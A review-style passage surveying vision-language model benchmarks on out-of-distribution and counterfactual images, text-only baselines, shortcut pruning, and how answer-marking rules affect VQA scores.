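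Suppose that, for a photo of someone cooking, a matching model gives "person" a score of 0.70, "oven" 0.20 and "bottle" 0.01. The bottle fails both rules, and the oven fails the second. As written, at most one object per image can pass the second rule, so an oven in a kitchen can count as OOD because a person is also in the photo. This makes the category much broader than objects that don't belong in the scene.

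The benchmark has about 22,000 OOD-S and 18,000 OOD-H questions. Each object appears in two questions, such as "Does this image contain a bottle?" and "Does this image not contain a bottle?", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. Lin and colleagues made the ID questions by pairing images and categories at random and removing the flagged pairs.

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the ten models they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

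| Model | Part of the benchmark | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | All | 84.79 | 64.54 | 63.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | LVIS | 85.17 | 47.90 | 40.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 | All | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | LVIS | 87.68 | 51.58 | 35.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Cityscapes | 96.88 | 88.45 | 86.78 |
| GPT-4o | All | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
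| GPT-4o | LVIS | 93.09 | 58.30 | 41.69 |

All ten models do much worse on the flagged objects, but the drop depends heavily on the image source. Gemini loses 10 points on Cityscapes and 52 on LVIS. Qwen2.5-VL also does better on OOD-H, the harder set, than on OOD-S, so the harder set isn't harder for every model.

Scores below 50% on LVIS, such as 40%, suggest that the model often overlooks the object, which is easy to do with the dataset's many fine-grained categories. A model that doesn't notice the bottle answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, and gets both wrong, whereas random guessing would get half of them right. This is a simpler explanation than a learned prior, which similar scores revealed on VQA-CP.

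### Did the selection create part of the fall?

CLIP and BLIP-2 are used to select the objects that they match poorly. Many of these will be small, half-hidden or badly lit, which would make them harder for any model even if they were not unusual. AdVQA had a similar problem because it kept only questions that one model had answered wrongly.

Lin and colleagues varied the number of matching models they used to select the objects. The tested models scored highest when one matching model was used and lower when two were. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that selecting with two models comes closer to the true OOD data, but it could equally mean that objects missed by two models are harder to see. Neither explanation accounts well for the result of adding a third model, which raised scores again for all but one of the tested models.

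They also replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with other matching models. Accuracy on the COCO images changed by at most 2.2 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular selector. Models that resemble the selector also don't lose more accuracy than others. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, which Lin and colleagues list as using CLIP's image encoder, lose 22 and 24 points between ID and OOD-H, while InternVL2.5, which has its own encoder, loses 33. In text-only tests, by contrast, Phang and colleagues found that models resembling the selector were usually at a disadvantage.

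On average, models lose about as much accuracy on ordinary difficult images as on OOD-H. Lin and colleagues used an object detector to collect the COCO objects it was least sure about, which they count as ID. This collection includes 206 of the 5,079 OOD-H objects from COCO, about 4%. Across the nine models tested on both sets, average accuracy is 93.3% on the ID questions, 74.6% on OOD-H and 74.1% on the detector's difficult objects.

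Lin and colleagues emphasise that the two sets are hard for different models. Gemini loses 25 points on OOD-H and 6 on the detector's objects, whereas LLaVA-NeXT loses 15 and 33. Across the nine models, the two losses correlate at −0.65 (p = 0.059). This is some evidence that the sets are difficult in different ways, but it doesn't show that either lies outside the training data.

Lin and colleagues examined 50 open models with documented training data that included COCO. They applied the selection rules to COCO's training images and checked whether any text used in training mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of objects mentioned was at most 5%. The models may still have been trained on many other images with similar objects in the background. Many of the 50 are also different sizes of the same few designs, so they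 aren't independent cases. For closed models, Lin and colleagues use the fall in accuracy as evidence that the data are OOD, so it is circular to explain the fall by saying that the data are OOD.

Selection probably accounts for part of the fall, but we can't tell how much from these results. A test could measure this by comparing objects of the same kind, size and visibility in scenes where people would and wouldn't expect them.

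### Misleading patterns from real errors: SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead of rarity. They looked for cases in which a model relies on something that often accompanies an answer but doesn't settle it. An umbrella, for example, may lead a model to call the weather rainy although the sun is visibly shining. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, as follows:

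1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then went through its errors and named a misleading feature where it found one. This left 1,717 questions, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. An image generator made ten pictures from each description.
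4. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 pictures. A pattern stayed in the benchmark if at least one of them scored at least 30 points lower with the feature present.

The result is 124 patterns, each with its original question and ten synthetic ones that contain the misleading feature, for a total of 1,364 questions. The pictures without the feature serve as a control, which OODBench lacks. If a model recognizes sunny weather except when somebody in the picture holds an umbrella, its errors are unlikely to come from a general inability to recognize sunny weather.

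The threshold is lenient, though. A model with a 50% chance of being right on every picture, with or without the feature, would still get at least three fewer pictures right with the feature about 13% of the time. At least one of three such models would do so about 35% of the time. In fact, 124 of the 194 candidates (64%) passed, so most of the patterns are probably real, but some may have passed by luck.

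The 15 tested models were released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives a selection, again in percent.

| Model | Original questions | Synthetic pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.00 | 41.60 | 77.87 |
| o4-mini | 33.87 | 50.45 | 83.69 |
| o3 | 31.94 | 50.34 | 85.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.32 | 35.27 | 81.89 |
| GPT-4o | 17.26 | 47.21 | 82.18 |
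| Random guessing | 40.70 | 40.70 | 40.70 |

All 15 models score below chance on the original questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores highest. The ordinary questions come from the same benchmarks in the same proportions, so the source doesn't explain the gap.

The selection of questions strongly affects GPT-4o's score. The original questions are ones it had previously answered wrongly, and it has the lowest score on them, 17%, but the third-highest on the synthetic pictures. The 17% is therefore not a fair measure of its susceptibility to tempting wrong answers. The other models' answers were not used to select the questions, yet those models also score below chance, so models in general must tend to choose the tempting wrong answers.

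When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o that the picture might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them before answering, its score on the original questions rose from 16.13% to 41.94%. When they asked it only to reason step by step, it scored 25.00%.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the patterns and tested it on others. Training on original questions raised its score on the unseen patterns from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on the more numerous synthetic pictures raised it to 78.4%. Training on ordinary questions produced a score of 34.4%, so extra practice with the format doesn't explain the gains.

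They suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distractions and taking in the whole scene. But every training picture contained a tempting wrong answer, so the model could instead have learned to reject whatever answer looked most obvious. That would also work on the test patterns, but it would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. In VQA-CP, taking a model's second choice similarly helped on the test and hurt on ordinary questions. The test portion is also small, with about 25 patterns.

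### Pictures that contradict what everyone knows

Researchers can make counterfactual images without knowing what a model was trained on, as long as they alter a fact so familiar that any model will have learned it. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of well-known subjects, such as the number of stripes in the Adidas logo, and then asked a neutral question about it. They had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals and Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and add a leg. After discarding poor images by hand, they had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, and asked about each, "How many legs does this animal have?"

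Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100% on the unmodified pictures. When the pictures were edited to give each animal an extra leg, average accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. Average accuracy was 0.44% on altered car logos and 17.57% on altered shoe logos. The bird result is based on only 23 animals, each shown in three sizes with two wordings of the question. The five models gave 690 answers in total about these birds, and about seven were right.

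The perfect score on the unmodified pictures is weak evidence that the models can count, because a model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" without counting its legs. The models may not be able to count legs at all. *CounterCount* (2026), a dataset of similar image pairs, also argues that correct answers on ordinary images tell us little about how closely a model looked.

Vo and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in several ways. They recorded how often a model gave the usual answer, because a model that merely counts badly should also give other wrong answers. They also blanked out the background of the altered images, which raised accuracy by 21.09 points. The altered part was as large and sharp as before, so the models must have been able to make out some of the changes they had missed. But blanking the background also removes clutter, which could help a model with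 weak vision too.

In a third, cleaner experiment, Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered image, and accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points. The name doesn't make the stripes harder to see, so expectation must have caused this drop, though the effect is small.

Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as a model's reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. This is a correlation, and models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest.

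*CounterCount* provides broader evidence on whether models can see the unusual detail. Its 16 models averaged 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on counterfactual ones, while people scored close to 100%. In most of their errors, the models gave the usual count. Steering their attention towards the parts to be counted moved their answers towards what the picture showed, so they had the visual information but underused it. Warning a model that the count might be unusual also helped. Solved examples in the prompt that contradict the usual answer might help too. The images are synthetic because natural photographs that differ only in a count are extremely hard to find.

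The prompts in ViLP, an earlier benchmark, contain statements that favour the usual answer. Vo and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell whether a wrong answer came from the model's own expectation or from the prompt. According to their comparison, ViLP has 600 counterfactual images, and the best model on its leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, scored 70.0%. This higher score doesn't show that ViLP is an easier test of priors, because it mostly asks models to identify things rather than count them.

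Newer models still make errors of this kind, as GPT-5.5 did in Ma, Zhuang and colleagues' 2026 test of rare scenes. Those scenes were unusual but possible, so the results aren't comparable with those for five-legged dogs.

### Does a closer look help?

If models fail because they can't see the unusual detail, enlarging it should help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with two linked benchmarks. One of them, PriVE-Bench, pairs ordinary and counterfactual images on five subjects: missing or added objects, counting, fashion, common objects and brain scans. Each answer is scored as correct, as biased if it gives what is usually true instead of what the image shows, or as "other" if it is unclear or irrelevant.

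Among 2025 models, GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the ordinary images and 46.7% on the counterfactual ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Sun and colleagues found that the additional errors tended to match the usual fact, which suggests the models relied on priors. But GPT-5 also got more than a fifth of the ordinary questions wrong, so some of its errors on the altered images probably have other causes.

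In the brain scans, for example, Sun and colleagues replaced the tumour region in one type of MRI scan with the same region from another type, and models had to detect the mismatch. A model could fail because it relies on the rest of the scan, or because it has never learned how the two types differ. The reported averages give this subject the same weight as each of the other four.

The prompts are another complication because, in the main experiment, they state the usual fact before asking about the picture. Sun and colleagues intended this as a stress test, and the scores would presumably be higher with neutral questions like those Vo and colleagues used.

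PriVE-Tools then gives the models the same questions with the relevant part of the image boxed, outlined, cropped or enlarged. Sun and colleagues prepared these views in advance, so a model didn't have to decide where to look, and the views contained no labels or hints about the answer. They compared each view with the plain image on the same examples. They also tracked the "other" answers, because a tool could reduce biased answers merely by making a model less likely to give a definite answer.

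Crops and enlarged views improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had a weak or negative effect on several of the open models, which came from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. So the closed models failed partly because the detail was too hard to see. The open models' results are harder to interpret. These models may have relied on prior expectations despite a clear view, or they may be bad at combining a close-up with the full picture.

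### Answering shifted questions and refusing impossible ones: MMOOC

The questions in the tests so far always have a correct answer. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark with more than 41,000 items, also includes questions that a model should decline, labeled "out of context". A question is labeled "shifted in-context" if something about it is wrong or misleading but the picture still supports an answer.

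A shifted question may contain a false premise that doesn't affect its main point, ask for two things when only one is visible, or match the image in only one detail. An unanswerable question may depend on an object that isn't there, something outside the frame, an ambiguous phrase, missing steps in a logical problem, or background facts such as a stranger's name. Models lose marks for refusing shifted questions or answering unanswerable ones.

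The score for shifted questions is the average of accuracy and a rating of the explanation. The score for unanswerable questions is the average of the refusal rate and a similar rating. The judges are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are not among the models tested. On a sample of 2,000 responses, their judgments about refusals matched human judgments 96.78% of the time.

The table averages the published scores over the categories for open-ended questions, where a model writes its own answer.

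| Model | Shifted but answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 46.9 |
| o1 | 70.8 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 73.3 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9 | 27.1 |

Most models are much better at answering shifted questions than at refusing impossible ones. Gemma-4-26B has the best balance of those shown here.

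The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest closed models in the study, are surprising. Claude scores slightly lower on the shifted questions than LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023. Excessive caution can't be the reason, since a cautious model would do well on the unanswerable questions, and Claude does badly on those too. On shifted yes/no questions, however, it averages 81.2, close to the best models. The low scores may therefore be due to something about the longer answers or how the judges mark them, so it would be premature to conclude that these models are worse than GPT-4o at handling misleading context.

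The selection of items may also favour some models. GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen3.5-122B helped write the questions, and Zhu and colleagues kept generated items only if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 agreed on whether they were answerable. This should give GPT-4o an advantage, whereas selection in SpuriVerse put it at a disadvantage. Yet GPT-4o scored only 46.9 on unanswerable questions. It had presumably judged many of these questions unanswerable when asked directly, and so could tell that something was missing, but it often tried to answer them in the test.

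MMOOC takes some of its items from existing benchmarks, using the same method as MM-UPD. In MM-UPD, the wording revealed which questions were unanswerable. A text-only check would show whether MMOOC has the same flaw.

### Rare, atypical or contrary to expectation

These tests all go by the name of OOD or something close to it, but they measure different things.

| Test | What makes an item unusual | Other possible reasons for failure |
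|---|---|---|
| OODBench | The object matches the image poorly, according to other models | The object is small or hidden |
| SpuriVerse | The picture contains a cue that suggests a wrong answer | The question is hard or ambiguous |
| *Vision Language Models Are Biased* | A familiar subject breaks a well-known rule | The model counts badly |
| ViLP | The picture and a statement in the prompt conflict | The model trusts the prompt |
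| PriVE-Bench | The picture contradicts a fact that the prompt recalls | The model trusts the prompt or lacks the skill |
| MMOOC | The question is misleading or has no answer | The model is reluctant to refuse, or the marking is off |

An item can be unusual in one sense but not in another. Bottles in the background of a kitchen are common on the web, even if captions don't mention them. Umbrellas in sunshine are less typical than umbrellas in rain, but not rare. A five-legged dog is both rare and contrary to expectation. None of these tests can establish that an item was absent from a closed model's training data, so it is safer to describe the results as failures on atypical or surprising items than as out-of-distribution failures.

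A model can form an expectation from the image itself, not just from its training data. Vo and colleagues drew new grids in which the number of circles per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models could not have learned that cell's count from the web, yet they often gave the number that fit the surrounding pattern. A test built only from examples that are rare in training data would miss this kind of error.

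An experiment has to change either expectation or perception and hold the other fixed to separate their effects. Writing "Adidas" on an altered shoe strengthens the expectation without hiding the stripes, and accuracy falls. Enlarging the altered part makes it easier to see without changing the usual fact, and accuracy rises for the closed models in PriVE-Tools. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. They can also reinforce each other, as Kervadec and colleagues' "perfect sight" experiment suggested in 2020.

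## How much can be answered without the image?

A blind test gives a vision-language model a benchmark's questions without the images. How much the model still gets right depends heavily on the benchmark. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, on 522 open-ended visual tasks with the media removed, and the model passed only four on all three attempts. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 46.1% of its questions across ten domains, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 77 points in one domain and by about one point in another.

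Some blind successes are luck. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once, mostly when a question had two possible answers. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) therefore corrects for chance:

share kept = (blind accuracy − c) / (accuracy with the image − c)

where c is the score expected from guessing, which is 1/k for a question with k options and zero for a free-form answer. Without images, a small model kept 83% of its accuracy on a benchmark called BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of another, MathVerse. After the correction, the shares were 27% and 66%. These numbers imply that on BLINK the model scored only about 1.3 times chance even with the image, so it had little to lose.

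### Which part of the text helps?

Blind tests can also remove part of the text. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of input on 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score about 22%.

| Input | Mean of 13 open-model configurations | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71 | 32.1 |
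| Image and options | 43.84 | 52.3 |
| Question and options | 53.96 | 61.6 |
| Image, question and options | 62.63 | 73.3 |

Adding the image to the question raises the open models' scores by only about nine points. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because a patient's age and symptoms legitimately narrow down a diagnosis, but it makes a score of 63% a poor measure of how well a model reads medical images.

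Another variant replaces the image instead of removing it. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) substitutes unrelated, blank and noise images. This keeps the input in its usual form, but an unrelated picture may mislead the model, so replacing the image can give different results from removing it.

### What can a model learn from the test set's text?

An ordinary blind test is "zero-shot", meaning that the model hasn't been trained on the benchmark, so the test can miss patterns that are easy to exploit once a model has learned them. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, have the answer "2", but a model can't use this pattern without knowing about it.

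To find such patterns, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose the Test-Set Stress-Test. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts, or folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds. It receives no images.
3. Test it on the remaining fold. Each question gets a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a mark that gives partial credit for being close.
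4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it, then average the scores.
5. Subtract the same model's zero-shot score, to separate what it learned from the test set from what it already knew.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
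| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

The gains are largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, for example, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, while a bookcase is the correct answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

MMStar serves as a control because its questions were selected to require the image. Its zero-shot score is almost the same as the 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary blind test would show little difference between the two. But training raises the score by 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions and by only 5.4 on MMStar.

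Training on the text of MMMU, a collection of university-level questions, hardly helps Qwen2-7B, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to knowledge from pretraining. A small gain from training on a benchmark's text therefore doesn't mean that the benchmark requires vision.

The exact gains vary between runs and with details of the method. On CV-Bench they ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs, and on MMMU the gain was 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted top answers instead of averaging probabilities. The VSI-Bench result is more robust. Several questions can concern the same room, so a model might learn about a room from one fold and use that in another, but keeping each room's questions in the same fold lowered the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

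### Better scores with and without the video

A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test answers, because training data from the same templates contain them too. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions they made about other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates, then tested it with and without the video.

| | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
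| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The model improved almost as much without the video as with it, so most of the gain doesn't require seeing the room. The scores with video are therefore not enough, on their own, to conclude that the model became much better at judging space. It may still have learned some spatial skill that answers some of the same questions as the guessing rules, since a question it can now answer both ways raises both scores.

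### Answers about images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to read a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. The rate of such descriptions rose to 90–100% for most models when they were told to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations.

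Models also rarely point out missing images in benchmark conditions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions with the images removed. Only 9.2% of the responses mentioned that necessary visual evidence was missing. Accuracy fell from 35.5% with images to 21.0% without them.

Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video, and measured what share of its accuracy each model kept without them. Averaged over the benchmarks, each model kept 70–80%. The share varied more by benchmark, from 60% to 99% when averaged over the models.

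These percentages include lucky guesses. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, correctly without images. That is 43.9%, or 67% of its normal accuracy of 65.5%. Each question has five options, so correcting for chance lowers the share to

(43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20) = 52%

Guessing inflates the share of accuracy kept without the image even more on yes/no questions. A model with 80% accuracy would keep 62.5% of it by guessing at random, which gives 50% accuracy. On MedXpertQA-MM, the share is still large after correcting for guessing, so luck explains only part of the result.

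The models also answered partly because of the prompts, which indicated that there was an image and, for most of the benchmarks, required the models to choose an option. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that the model reasons differently when it assumes an image exists. The new instruction also asked for a written reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption. A blind test that tells the model the image is missing may understate how much can be answered from the text alone.

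Training can have a larger effect than prompting here too. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation of why models learn to ignore images. Training rewards a model for predicting the answer A from the question Q and image V. The most it can gain by using the image is

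lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with it = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the image adds little, a model that doesn't use it does almost as well in training as one that does. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't trained to indicate when an image is missing or doesn't match the question.

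### Cues in the answer options

The options alone let the open models in Wang and colleagues' study beat chance by more than seven points. A model trained specifically to guess from the options reached 38.12% on a held-out part of the data. (It also received the name of each question's source dataset.)

To find out which cues matter, Wang and colleagues edited the options while keeping the correct answer the same. If the correct option was noticeably long, they lengthened one or two wrong ones. If words like "always", "never" or "only" made a wrong option implausible, they reworded that option. They also edited questions in which only the correct option specified something like a location or direction. They then tested 17 model configurations on each version 20 times.

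| Cue removed | Questions | Mean change in accuracy, points | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 306 | −6.58 | −1.8 |
| Absolute or conspicuous wording | 101 | −3.50 | −1.4 |
| Spatial or prepositional wording | 101 | −4.77 | −0.5 |

GPT-5.4 was less affected than the average model, and none of its three changes is clearly different from zero. The largest drop from removing length cues was 10.7 points, for the small Qwen3.5-2B.

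A longer wrong option might also be more plausible, which would make the question harder for a legitimate reason. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested shortening the correct option. Given only the options, models chose the correct option 6.79 points less often after it was shortened. In 21 cases where the text was unchanged, the difference was only 0.27 points. Shortening can remove meaning as well as length, but the two experiments together are good evidence that length itself affects which option models choose.

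The drops apply only to questions selected for having the cue. The correct option was the single longest in about 22% of all the questions. If removing the cue lowered accuracy on these questions by 6.58 points, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.4 points. Length therefore accounts for a small part of what the models can answer without images.

A cue can also be present without affecting the answer. Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 medical images. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 3.55 points, while GPT-5.4's fell by only 0.05.

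### Removing only part of the image

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed visual information gradually. A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of "image tokens", which it processes together with the words. On POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, randomly deleting 75% of these tokens lowered the scores of two models by only about three points. The scores of two others did not fall steadily as more tokens were deleted.

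This doesn't show that the models answer from text, because all seven models tested fell to between 50% and 57%, close to chance, when Lan and colleagues removed the whole image. The remaining image tokens may repeat much of the deleted information, or a rough impression of the scene may be enough for these questions. The deletion also happens after the image encoder has mixed information between different parts of the picture, so the remaining tokens can still describe the missing parts. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that image tokens become partly interchangeable, and that their usefulness depends on the task.

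Editing the picture itself avoids the mixing problem. With 75% of the image area blacked out, the models still scored 76–81%. Lan and colleagues then covered the object in question with a black mask of the same shape. In 67–94% of cases, the models answered that the object was there. However, its outline remained visible, which is reasonable evidence for some objects. Covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the range to 44–84%.

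The strongest test replaced the object with an unrelated one, so that "yes" was always wrong. Six models answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases. They were probably relying on the surroundings, such as a baseball field that suggests a glove. An ordinary blind test can't detect this shortcut because the shortcut depends on the image.

### Does answerable mean answered?

A model that can answer a question from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. Research on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, supports this possibility. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a model could label correctly from part of the input and edited the rest so that a different label became correct. Models given the full input used the edited context, even when the unedited part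 strongly suggested the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets, but found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and data.

A blind score measures how much of a benchmark can be answered without the image, but it doesn't establish how a model reached any particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image to look for reliance on text, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy. A model that can both guess the answer from the text and see it in the image would be expected to give the same correct answer both times. Changing the image so that the correct answer changes is more informative. In the counterfactual tests by Vo and colleagues, models often kept the usual answer, so the worry that they rely on shortcuts instead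 of the image is justified for some questions.

A low score without the image doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with the label hidden in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. Neither sentence reveals the label alone, so partial-input tests miss the shortcut, but a model that receives both can score perfectly without understanding either. The rules behind VQA-CE work similarly, combining a word in the question with an object in the picture.

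### What happens when designers remove the guessable questions?

Brown and colleagues also propose Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches. It recalculates the scores after each batch because removing questions changes which of the remaining answers a model can predict. It stops when it has removed a chosen number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

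Hand-written filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions to produce the released version, VSI-Bench-Debiased. This lowered the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same share of questions at random left it at 12.4. Automatic pruning within each question type, at the same removal rate, produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7 points. On MMMU, pruning 100 questions had no more effect than random removal.

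Pruning also changes which skills a benchmark tests. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore present the pruned benchmark as a separate test, whose scores should not replace those on the original. Which questions are flagged also depends on the diagnostic model. When they used LLaMA-3-8B instead of Qwen2-7B, the two lists of the 1,000 most suspicious questions overlapped by only about 60%.

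Asadi and colleagues' method, B-Clean, is more drastic. It removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions may have been perfectly good. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right with a probability of

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

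so the method would discard about half of the questions for which the text is no help at all. It also favours questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% *with* the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The rankings of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but only between second and third place and by two points or less, which is within the margin of error for about 500 questions.

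Wang and colleagues' cleaned set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, shows a similar effect. Models score 5.21% from the text alone, far below chance, and 26.59% with the full input. They score slightly higher, 28.47%, with the image and options but no question. Medical experts examined 70 errors and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the questions or data. A filter that keeps questions that models get wrong will also tend to keep faulty ones.

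Rewriting questions or choosing different objects can remove a shortcut while still testing the same skill. VSI-Bench asks for the size of household objects. Its dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can guess their size accurately without the video. Ceiling lights vary much more, averaging 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. Brown and colleagues suggest dropping categories like dishwashers or sampling more varied examples, so that a model has to judge the size of the object in the video.

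## How much of the score depends on prompt wording and marking?

A VQA score depends on whether the answer is right, whether it has the form the marking rule expects, and whether the prompt's wording pushed the model towards that answer or form. A model can therefore read an image correctly and still get no credit. Researchers can separate the first two factors by marking the same answers again in a different way, but they have to run the model again with other prompts to isolate the effect of wording.

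### Marking one answer in several ways

*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was shown a photograph of a jet and asked "What airline is this?" The model answered "Air France", but the reference answer was "Airfrance". Exact match ignores capital letters but not spaces, so the answer scores zero.

A semantic judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. Here it should accept the model's answer, since both answers name the same airline.

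Some benchmarks use a compromise called ANLS, which gives partial credit for similar spelling. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one answer into the other, divides by the length of the longer answer, and subtracts the result from 1. Scores below 0.5 become zero. "Air France" has ten characters, including the space, so an answer that gets one of them wrong scores 0.9.

| Reference | Model's answer | Exact match | ANLS | By meaning |
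|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfrance | Air France | 0 | 0.90 | Right |
| C-5 | The women's gym is located in C-5. | 0 | 0 | Right |
| C-5 | C-6 | 0 | 0.67 | Wrong |

The middle row is another real case from the same study, and the last row is invented. ANLS tolerates a stray space, but it gives no credit to a correct answer written as a full sentence and two-thirds credit to an answer that names the wrong room.

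### How many recorded errors are acceptable answers?

Ye and colleagues ran six models on six benchmarks with over 41,000 questions in total. They gave a semantic judge, DeepSeek-Chat, more than 37,000 answers that the official rules had marked wrong. The table shows the share of these answers that the judge accepted as correct. The middle columns cover four open models: InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

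| Benchmark | Open models, acceptable errors (%) | Open models, mean gain in score (points) | GPT-5.4, acceptable errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in scenes) | 28.5–47.7 | 9.2 | 39.8 |
| TextVQA (text in scenes) | 21.2–32.2 | 4.9 | 31.0 |
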